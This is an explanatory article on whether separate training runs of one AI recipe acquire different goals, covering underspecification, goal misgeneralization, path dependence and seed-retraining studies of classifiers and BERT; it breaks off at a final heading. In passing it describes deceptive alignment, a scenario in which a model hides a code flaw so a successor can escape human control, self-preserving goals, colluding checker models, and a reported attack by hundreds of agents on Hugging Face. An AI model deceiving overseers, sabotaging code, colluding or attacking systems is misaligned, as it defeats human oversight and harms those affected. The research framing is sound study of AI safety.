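# Whether independent training runs of one recipe produce different goals

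## What a training run is, and what it means for two models to have different goals

Most AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights and feeds the network data in small batches. For each batch, the developer measures how far the network's output falls short of an objective, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. After many thousands of these steps, the developer stops, and the resulting weights are the trained model.

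A training recipe is everything the developer fixes before training: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the objective, the optimizer and the schedule. A training run is one complete execution of a recipe, and it yields one trained model. Training involves chance, so two runs of one recipe yield models with different weights. The two models usually score about the same in the developer's tests, but they may behave differently in situations that neither the training nor the tests covered. For example, they could pursue different goals.

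The question matters in practice because developers often run many copies of one trained model. Training is expensive and copying is nearly free, so a developer can spread the cost of one system over millions of running instances, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Such instances can act together. In August 2026 the research institute METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had attacked the company Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), though joint action does not establish that training gave them a common goal. A developer might try to guard against a model with a bad goal by having a second model check its work. If both models share an unintended goal, the checker has the same reason to let a bad action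 through. If separate runs produce different goals, a second run might catch what the first would hide. But agents with different goals can also come into conflict, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as a separate failure from collusion, where agents cooperate although people do not want them to.

### Runs, seeds and lineages

Chance enters a training run mainly through the initialization, which is the set of random weights the network has before training starts, and through the order in which the network sees the data. A computer takes its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) presents fifty runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the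 initialization and the data order in these runs. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that takes a series of actions) learns from rewards by trial and error. Chance also affects this kind of training through the actions the agent happens to try early on, which determine the situations it learns from later.

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes an unreliable assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using examples of good answers and rewards for responses that people or other programs rate highly. A developer can post-train one base model many times, which costs far less than pretraining again. All the models descended from one pretraining run form a lineage, and models from separate lineages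 share no trained weights.

Two models can therefore have more or less of their training in common:

| Two models | Lineage | Initialization and data order in pretraining | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one trained model | One, with identical weights | Same | Same |
| Two post-training runs on one base model | One | Same | Same pretraining; post-training may differ |
| Reruns from one seed | Separate | Same | Same |
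| Runs from different seeds | Separate | Different | Same |
| Models from different developers | Separate | Different | Different |

A rerun from the same seed generally does not reproduce the original exactly, because large training jobs split their arithmetic over many graphics processors, which add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Each order rounds a little differently, and the small differences can grow as training goes on. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) worked on each model, and found that models from such reruns were only slightly more alike than models from different seeds.

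An accident in the PolyPythias collection also shows that a rerun can't be treated as a copy of the original model. According to the collection's documentation, three models have the data order of an earlier model, Pythia-160M, and a fresh initialization. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports, from a check of the released files, that the three actually started from Pythia-160M's own initial weights, which makes them imperfect reruns of it. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from Pythia-160M's as those of models trained on the data in a different order. This is little evidence about goals, because distance between weights is a poor guide to difference in behaviour.

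The last row of the table calls for caution. When models from two companies behave differently, the difference may come from the recipe, the seed or both, and the comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed. Only repeated runs of one recipe isolate chance, and those are scarce because training takes so much computation. The experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) on models of three billion weights used about 1.07 trillion tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process). The researchers ran most configurations once and used three seeds only for the one most important to their conclusions. Studies with many seeds mostly use small models to limit computation.

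### What counts as a goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI systems. A behavioural definition suits experiments on training runs. Under this definition, a model's goal is the objective that best explains what it pursues when it acts competently out of distribution (in situations unlike those in its training).

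The idea of inferring goals from behaviour owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing mental states to a system is justified to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To test the hypothesis that the mouse's goal is the cheese, the paper takes the most random behaviour that would still obtain the cheese 80% of the time and measures how well it predicts the mouse's actual moves. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to those moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing left or right by coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the degree to which the mouse is directed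 at the cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score depends on how closely the mouse's behaviour is tied to the cheese's location, not on whether it moves towards or away from it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states that a model's behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the model has no internal representation of that goal and no "desire" to pursue it. The model does have to be competent, however. In one of the paper's examples, researchers rewarded an agent in a simulated 3D world for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and a bot that knew the order accompanied it during training. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the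 agent kept following it, steering well around obstacles even though it was penalized repeatedly. This behaviour is explained by a goal of following the partner, not by a goal of visiting the spheres in the right order. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. It was no longer doing anything competently, so there was no goal to attribute to it. Only the failure with the misleading bot is goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent out of distribution but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

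### Why test scores cannot settle the matter

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. An agent with either objective would also have scored the same on a test using more levels of this kind. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call the coin the intended objective and the right-hand end the behavioural objective. The latter is also an example of a proxy goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training but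 differs from it elsewhere.

Their formal treatment shows what goes wrong with the scores. They infer an objective from behaviour by Bayes' rule: the probability of an objective, given the behaviour observed, is proportional to the probability of that behaviour under the objective times the probability the observer gave the objective beforehand. Writing τ for the observed course of play, and comparing only the two candidates, this gives

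P(coin | τ) / P(right end | τ) = [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | right end)] × [P(coin) / P(right end)]

On the training levels, both objectives reward exactly the same play, so the first bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change, however many of these levels the observer watches. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can change them.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under a set of tests if they assign the same probability to every possible test result. This equivalence implies nothing about the model's behaviour outside the tests. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), the same holds for an observer who has watched an AI system act in one domain and has to predict its choices in another.

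Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's weights that both do well on the training data but differ on other data. They write that which one training reaches depends on inductive bias (the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) and on random effects such as the initialization. If inductive bias dominates, every run of a recipe should end with the same goal, intended or not, whereas goals should vary between runs if the random effects dominate. Training is underspecified when it leaves this choice open, a condition experimenters have also found in image and text classifiers. Path dependence is the degree to which the result depends on the particular course of a run.

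Moving the coin doesn't fully identify the agent's goal either. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents did, such as heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. When they tested a version of the game in which the agent could walk through that wall, it kept going right, which is evidence against that explanation. Still, a goal found this way is only the best explanation among those someone thought to test.

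Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take this further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The mouse's goal could be to eat this piece of cheese or any cheese, and to eat it now or to claim it now and eat it later. Each is a slightly different goal, and they see no general way to tell a goal from a more finely specified version of it. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and only reflects the fit between a formal model and the system it describes. This objection only partly undermines comparisons between training runs. If one model goes for the coin and another runs past it on the same levels, the two differ however finely anyone describes coins. A finding that two models have the same goal is less certain, because it holds only at the level of detail tested, and a finer test might still separate them.

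Behaviour can mislead in other ways. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model may miss a target because it lacks the ability, and that a model with a bad goal may behave well for as long as that serves the goal. In their own experiment, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, steer through small grids to a marked square. Some of the grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the square in 98.9% of attempts, yet it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its inefficient moves went towards the key. This could be a weak goal of collecting keys or mere distraction, and the moves alone are not enough to tell which. The researchers therefore also trained probes, small programs that read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the target square were, along with some of the moves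 the model was about to make. They take this as a reason to study models' internal activity as well as their behaviour. That is fair, but they had set the target themselves, and it is harder to find a goal that training produced without anyone specifying it. Almost all the evidence on independent runs is about behaviour.

### Three ways in which goals can differ

Two models can pursue different goals. For example, two CoinRun agents might both ignore the coin, but one might run to the right-hand end of the level regardless of what is there, while the other runs to the nearest tall wall. Both goals are unintended, and testing the agents on a level with a tall wall in the middle would distinguish them.

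Two models can also differ in whether they have an unintended goal at all. One run might produce an agent that goes to the coin wherever it lies, and another an agent that ignores the coin. This difference matters most to a developer who hopes to use one model to check another, because it would leave at least one sound model to do the checking. An unintended goal can also be partly present. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes of a game in which it gathered apples, which earned reward, and shields, which protected it from monsters. Monsters were almost always present, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both did well. In longer test episodes, where the monsters were often all gone, the agent's behavior fell between the two. It kept collecting more shields than it needed but still ate some apples.

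Finally, goals can differ in whom they refer to. Suppose two runs each produce a model that acts to keep itself running. Both goals can be worded "keep me running", but "me" refers to a different system in each case, so the models are rivals if there is computing power for only one. Philosophers call such goals indexical. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a grid with one piece of cheese. In one version, both mice benefit whichever of them finds it. In the other, each gains only by getting there first. They use the two versions to show how quickly measurement becomes intractable once agents respond to one another. The example also shows that testing an agent alone can reveal little about whom its goal serves, since a mouse alone in the grid would walk to the cheese in both versions.

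How closely two models are related doesn't determine whether their goals conflict, partly because goals can be indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Two identical copies of a model can have conflicting goals if each acts to preserve its own running instance. If each acts to preserve the weights, their goals don't conflict, because any surviving copy satisfies both. Two models from different developers could aim at the same state of the world and so have good reason to cooperate. Finding that two runs behave alike when researchers test them separately is therefore evidence about what the models pursue, but much weaker evidence about whether they would act together.

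## Arguments for expecting the same goals or different ones

Whether two runs of one recipe end up with the same goal depends on how much chance can outweigh the inductive bias they share. AI safety researchers have argued about this mostly in essays and online discussions, and they have few experiments on goals to draw on.

### The argument for convergence

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued, mostly on economic grounds, that advanced AI systems would probably resemble one another closely. Developers would deploy many copies of one model or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to avoid paying for another training run. Competitors would buy access to the same system or copy the recipe that had worked, because a failed training run is so expensive.

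A commenter asked why the systems' unintended goals should be alike too. Hubinger answered that copies trivially share their goals and that fine-tuning probably preserves most of them. A deceptive model could also pass its goals on if developers used it to help build its successor. None of this applies to independent runs, but he added that models trained from scratch by the same basic process would usually acquire similar proxies, because the inductive bias favours the simpler or faster ones. Spelled out, that argument needs four premises:

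1. Runs of one recipe have the same inductive bias.
2. Several goals would score equally well in training, so the bias decides between them.
3. The bias favours one goal over the others, because it is the simplest or fastest.
4. Chance events during a run are too weak to override the bias.

If all four hold, the runs share a goal, whether or not it is the one their developer intended. Hubinger's later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network that learns to sort shapes into two classes, one always blue and the other always red. When the colours are swapped, the network could go by shape or by colour, and Hubinger says it always goes by colour. The CoinRun agents that ran to the right-hand end are a similar case from a game. But in both cases, one option is much easier to learn than the other. The argument is weaker where several proxies are about equally easy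 to learn.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model that hides a flaw in some code so that a later model can escape human control. The first model might do this without any bargain if it expects its successor to want the same things, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible when the models have similar architectures and training data. He expects the values of successive models, or of models that different companies train in similar ways, to be much closer to each other than to a given human's. But he also notes that training may shape AI motivations so strongly that they diverge more than human values do. Even if two models' values are closer to each other than to a human's, the models could still be rivals.

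The commenter who questioned Hubinger about unintended goals accepted that developers would use similar algorithms but expected a model's goals to depend on its fine-tuning data, which would vary between applications. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only points it at a task, and that whether the system pursues the task itself or some proxy is already settled by then. If he is right, varying the post-training of one base model would be a poor way to produce different goals.

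### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts two ways training could work. If path dependence is high, small differences early in training can change how the final model behaves in new situations. If it is low, similar runs reach much the same result regardless of differences along the way.

The post illustrates high path dependence with a diagram of four features, which are things a network learns to compute. The network can learn A or B early on. A makes a later feature, C, easier to learn, and B does the same for D, but C and D exclude each other. Suppose C is a willingness to accept correction, and D is a disposition to behave well only until training is over. In one run, the initial weights happen to lie close to A, so the optimizer strengthens A first, and the network then learns C easily. Once C handles the training examples, little error remains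 to push the weights towards D. In another run, the network learns B first and ends with D. The two models score the same in training but have opposite dispositions.

Low path dependence can take two forms in the post's diagrams. The network may learn A and B in either order and arrive at the same place. Or it may learn C or D, as before, and then a late feature E replaces whichever one it has. Two runs would then look different halfway through training but end up alike, and a developer who inspected them at that point would wrongly conclude that they would end up different.

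Evidence suggests that early accidents in training affect at least a network's internals. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny disturbances at the start of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect faded quickly as training went on. It measured the networks' weights and internal activity, which are only indirect evidence about goals. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found that small image networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy but kept different internal representations through 50,000 updates of shared training. Such networks could behave differently on unfamiliar images, but matching accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

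Something like feature E also occurs. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how far models deferred, on each question, to opinions stated in their prompts. In one lineage, K2-Horizon, the pattern across questions was fairly stable between neighbouring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). But it did little to predict the final model's pattern, because post-training changed which questions drew the most deference.

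Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible. For high path dependence, he cites fine-tuned copies of the early language model BERT that handled new data very differently from one another, and reinforcement learning setups that succeed in one run and fail in the next. For low path dependence, he cites networks that learn arithmetic haphazardly for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of training reaching a given solution was similar to the probability of finding it among random weights that fit the data, which suggests that the course of training matters little.

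That last finding supports low path dependence better than it supports convergence. If training resembles a random draw, separate runs agree reliably only if one solution has nearly all of the probability. If 60% of draws produced one goal and 40% another, two runs would differ 48% of the time, even though neither goal depended on the path.

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argued that almost every random start could lead to one outcome while a small deliberate change leads to another. He trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights, then removed the penalty after about 100 steps. After 5,000 more steps, the network still separated the data differently from one trained without the penalty. Another commenter agreed about the facts but wouldn't call this path dependence. If the first commenter is right, a developer who wants models with different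 goals might need to change the recipe briefly, because new seeds alone might not produce them.

### Fine-tuning, and learning from one's own behaviour

Robert Kirk argues in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that fine-tuning a large language model is path-dependent because pretraining stops early. Two fine-tuned models are linearly connected if the error never rises along the straight line between their weights, and connected models tend to generalize in similar ways. Kirk's evidence is that fine-tuned copies of BERT are often not connected, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, are connected.

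Kirk suggests that long pretraining leaves one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run relies on it. After shorter pretraining, many combinations of features would do equally well, and each run may pick a different one. The largest models see most of their data only once and stop training well before they stop improving, so he expects them to behave like BERT. He wrote the piece in about two hours and labelled it speculative. The analogy is the weak step. BERT and RoBERTa differ both in how much text they saw and in how close they came to the point where training stops helping, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. This is a problem for the prediction because modern models see far more text than either.

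Later work supports part of his conclusion. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two copies of a small language model differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and the other on safety data. After identical fine-tuning, checkpoints from the two copies matched on refusals, instruction-following and general ability, but the same further post-training then reduced one copy's tendency to refuse more than the other's. The copies differed in how well a behaviour survived, and the difference came from a change in the data, not the seed.

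Reinforcement learning may add path dependence of its own. Another commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expects most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from models influencing their own training data. In ordinary pretraining, a model reads the same text whatever it predicts, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning sees the consequences of the actions it takes. Suppose two routes lead to the same reward and the agent happens to succeed first on the left one. Training makes it more likely to go left, so it gathers more experience there, and a chance early success becomes a settled preference. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar effect, in which many current models probably finish training without learning ways of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

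Experiments give this argument mixed support. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained too heavily on their first experiences could suffer lasting damage. But the data such an agent later collected was good enough to learn from, and the agent couldn't use it, so the problem was in the network and not in the feedback loop. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now mostly explain such damage by measurable changes that stop networks learning, such as units that no longer respond to any input. An agent that can't learn is less competent, but that doesn't mean it has a different goal.

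Scores generally vary more between seeds after reinforcement learning than after training on examples, but the gap can be small. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three systems that answer questions with a search tool, using five seeds each. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.008 for both systems trained by reinforcement learning and 0.007 for the one trained on examples. If feedback loops made these runs diverge, the divergence had little effect on their average scores.

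### What "simplest" means

In his talk, Hubinger distinguishes simplicity from speed. A solution is simple if a short description in the weights can specify it, and fast if it needs little computation when the model runs. Selecting for simplicity can favour different goals than selecting for speed. For example, a deceptively aligned model performs well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. That goal can be very simple, such as having as many gold coins as possible in the long run. The model can use its general knowledge to work out what its developers want, so its weights needn't store their wishes separately. But this takes extra reasoning each time, which makes it slower than a model that has the intended goal.

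Within one recipe, the balance between simplicity and speed is the same in every run, so the conflict between them doesn't prevent convergence. But it makes the shared goal hard to predict, and a different recipe could favour a different goal. *The behavioral selection model* adds that people who discuss simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, while the whole arrangement of weights behind the behaviour may be complicated. A goal that is easy to state in English may therefore be hard for a network to learn.

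Hubinger's own case for deceptive alignment gives another reason to doubt convergence. He argues that many goals would lead a model to behave deceptively, since a model that wants stamps has the same reason to please its trainers as one that wants gold coins. Training would then favor neither goal by much. If path dependence is high, the model keeps whatever proxy it picked up earlier, so two runs could both produce deceptive models with different goals. If path dependence is low, a strong bias toward simplicity might still select the same goal each time.

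### Whether larger models vary less

Another argument for convergence comes from statistics. Let f(x) be a trained model's prediction for an input x and y(x) the correct answer. Averaged over training runs, the expected squared error is

E[(f(x) − y(x))²] = (E[f(x)] − y(x))² + E[(f(x) − E[f(x)])²]

plus any noise in the data. The last term is the variance, which measures how far individual models stray from the average model. Classical statistics expects it to grow with model size, but several studies of neural networks have found that it rises, peaks and then falls. If this continues, very large models should make nearly the same predictions in every run.

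Some results from language models fit this pattern. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code by reinforcement learning, with three seeds per setting. Across seeds, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. Larger language models also differ less across pretraining runs. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the scores of small models, with 1.3 billion weights, varied widely on several benchmarks even when the researchers fixed the data order and changed only the initialization.

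Low variance is weak evidence about goals, however, because researchers usually measure it on data like the training data, where a model pursuing a proxy behaves the same as one pursuing the intended goal. Even on ordinary tests, large models can still differ between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model of 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three seeds. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of problems they failed to answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

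### Path dependence depends on the method

The Greek result suggests that whether training is path-dependent is too broad a question, since one behaviour was fixed and another varied within the same three runs. The training method can also preserve or erase the effects of a network's starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks from initial weights of different overall sizes. With a basic optimizer taking small steps, accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% depending on the initial size, although every network had learned at least 99.5% of its training images. With Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts its steps to each weight, the spread was 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of the basic recipe removed the spread entirely. The researchers averaged over ten seeds for each size, so these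 figures show the effect of the scale of the initial weights, not differences between seeds.

Order can matter late in training too. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studied preference optimization, a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. One group of models trained for 200 steps at a setting of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The second group did worse on logic, averaging −0.12 against the first group's +0.29. But it also trained for twice as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting at 0.02.

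A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* proposed treating path dependence as a property of each training process, which developers could raise or lower. The evidence favours this view over the view that all AI training is path-dependent to the same degree.

### What each side predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about the experiments:

| Experiment | If inductive bias dominates | If chance and the path matter |
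|---|---|---|
| New seeds, tested where possible goals come apart | Nearly every run has the same goal | Goals differ, perhaps falling into a few distinct groups |
| Larger models | Runs agree more, including out of distribution | Runs agree on ordinary tests but may still differ out of distribution |
| Several post-training runs on one base model | Goals stay the same unless the recipe changes | Goals vary, probably more after reinforcement learning |
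| A brief change early in training | The effect disappears by the end | The effect lasts |

A difference between two recipes is not evidence for either side if researchers ran each only once. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives over three seeds each and found more variation between runs than between objectives. Under one objective, the measured effect ranged from −0.070 to +0.110, so a researcher with a single run could have reported a positive or a negative effect.

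## Image and text classifiers retrained with only the seed changed

Researchers have retrained image and text classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, dozens or hundreds of times with only the seed changed. Runs with nearly equal test scores sometimes behave alike on unfamiliar data and sometimes behave very differently.

### Underspecification and structural failure

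D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification in terms of a model's risk, which is its average error on new examples from the same source as its training data:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here P is the source of the data, f(X) is the model's prediction for the input X, Y is the correct label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same risk, close to the lowest possible. Developers estimate risk on examples they kept out of training, and they can't tell these models apart by that estimate. If the models behave differently on data from another source, an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines which behaviour the developer gets.

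Models can also fail in new situations for reasons unrelated to chance. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement that the rest of the picture may have lacked, so a model that used the ink would score better than one that ignored it. But that model would fail in a clinic if it is used before a doctor has drawn on the skin. They call this a structural failure. Every well-trained run should learn to use the ink and so fail in the same way. With underspecification, some of the equally good models would cope with the change and others wouldn't.

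Disagreement between runs is evidence of underspecification, but agreement isn't evidence against it. For example, the CoinRun agents generally ran to the right-hand end even though nothing structural forced them to.

### Two features that always agree

A very small model shows how the seed can decide. Suppose each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1, and in the training data both always equal the correct answer y. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. Its squared error on every training example is then

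(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Any weights that add up to 1 give zero error, so the model could rely wholly on x₁, wholly on x₂, or on any mixture. The two features also agree in held-out examples from the same source, so all these models get perfect test scores.

Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Here the slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so they always move by the same amount, and the difference between them stays exactly what it was before training. Two runs with different starting weights might go as follows:

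| | Starting w₁, w₂ | Final w₁, w₂ | Prediction when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Run B | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.6 |

When the two features disagree, run A classifies by the first and run B by the second. If the starting weights are equally likely to favour either feature, about half of all runs will use each one.

A small change to the data removes the disagreement between runs. If x₁ is +3 or −3 and x₂ is unchanged, the slope for w₁ is three times as steep as the slope for w₂, so training changes w₁ three times as much. Any run that starts from weights close to zero then ends near w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, and follows x₁ when the features disagree. The recipe is as underspecified as before, because infinitely many pairs of weights still fit the data perfectly, but the inductive bias towards the larger feature now has more effect than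 the random starting weights.

D'Amour and colleagues make a similar point with a model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. A β of 0.3 a day with a D of 10 days gives the same early growth as a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days, so early case counts can't distinguish the two pairs. In the researchers' simulations, pairs that fitted the early counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

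They also analysed a simplified neural network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. Two networks with independently drawn first layers had indistinguishable error on ordinary data, but the functions they computed were almost unrelated. The researchers could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error and barely changed the other's. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants one run to check another, because a weakness that comes from one run's random weights may not appear in a second run. But they designed the shift to hurt one particular network, and ordinary changes in the world don't target a network in this way.

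### The same test on pictures, patients and text

The study's experiments on working systems all follow one protocol. The researchers retrain a recipe several times, changing only the seed or another detail that shouldn't matter, and confirm that the models score about the same on held-out data. Then they apply stress tests, whose inputs differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. They check whether scores vary more on the stress tests than on the held-out data, and whether a model's held-out score predicts its stress score. If it does, some runs may be worse than others overall. They also look for signs that the differences are systematic rather than noise from a small test.

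For pictures, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times on ImageNet from a single pretrained copy. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which takes the ImageNet test photographs and damages them artificially, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Mean accuracy is in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points, in brackets:

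| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the damaged ones. On ObjectNet, accuracy hardly varied between runs, but any two runs gave different labels to about half the pictures. BiT, a larger network trained on more data, varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelation but more on contrast. These differences are real, but they are weak evidence of what rule each run learned. A network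 that labels one pixelated photograph in five correctly is mostly failing, and the runs differ in how badly they fail. The runs are more like the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down than the one that competently followed the wrong partner.

Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies estimated risk almost identically for the four familiar camera types but quite differently for the new one. In ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the researchers could attribute this to small samples for most types. The variation looked systematic for only one type, and the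 researchers call these results exploratory.

Their experiment with hospital records comes closer to showing that models learned different rules. They trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three network designs, to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure. Hospitals routinely test most patients' kidney function in the morning and test those who need closer watching at other hours too, so a model can infer risk from a test's timing as well as its result. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed laboratory tests that weren't directly relevant, all the models did worse, but by different amounts. Two models that differed only in seed relied on timing to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

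### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

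In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it. A model can therefore do well by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. The researchers tested for this shortcut with sentence pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow | Lowest to highest accuracy over 100 runs | Mean |
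|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0–66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9–67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12–72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0–4% | 1% |

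Results varied widely between runs in the first four rows and barely at all in the last, where every run made the same mistake. The runs also agreed closely on two related shortcuts, averaging 5% and 13% accuracy on the pairs where those shortcuts give the wrong answer. A developer who used one of these models to check another would catch some errors about who visited whom but almost none about passive sentences.

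McCoy and colleagues suggest that training favors many solutions equally, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine more or less arbitrarily which one a run reaches. They expect a stronger inductive bias, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence, to reduce the variation. An earlier experiment they describe supports the prediction about bias. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on data that fitted two different grammatical rules equally well. Some kinds learned the same rule every time, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other in the rest.

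*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that they fall into two groups. Models in one group made some use of grammar and did fairly well on the word-reuse pairs, while models in the other treated a sentence as little more than a collection of words and did badly on the pairs. Dividing the models by whether a path of low error connects their weights gave essentially the same two groups. This fits Kirk's argument about fine-tuned copies of BERT and suggests that the runs learned distinct solutions, rather than the same solution to different degrees.

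### Twenty-five pretraining runs

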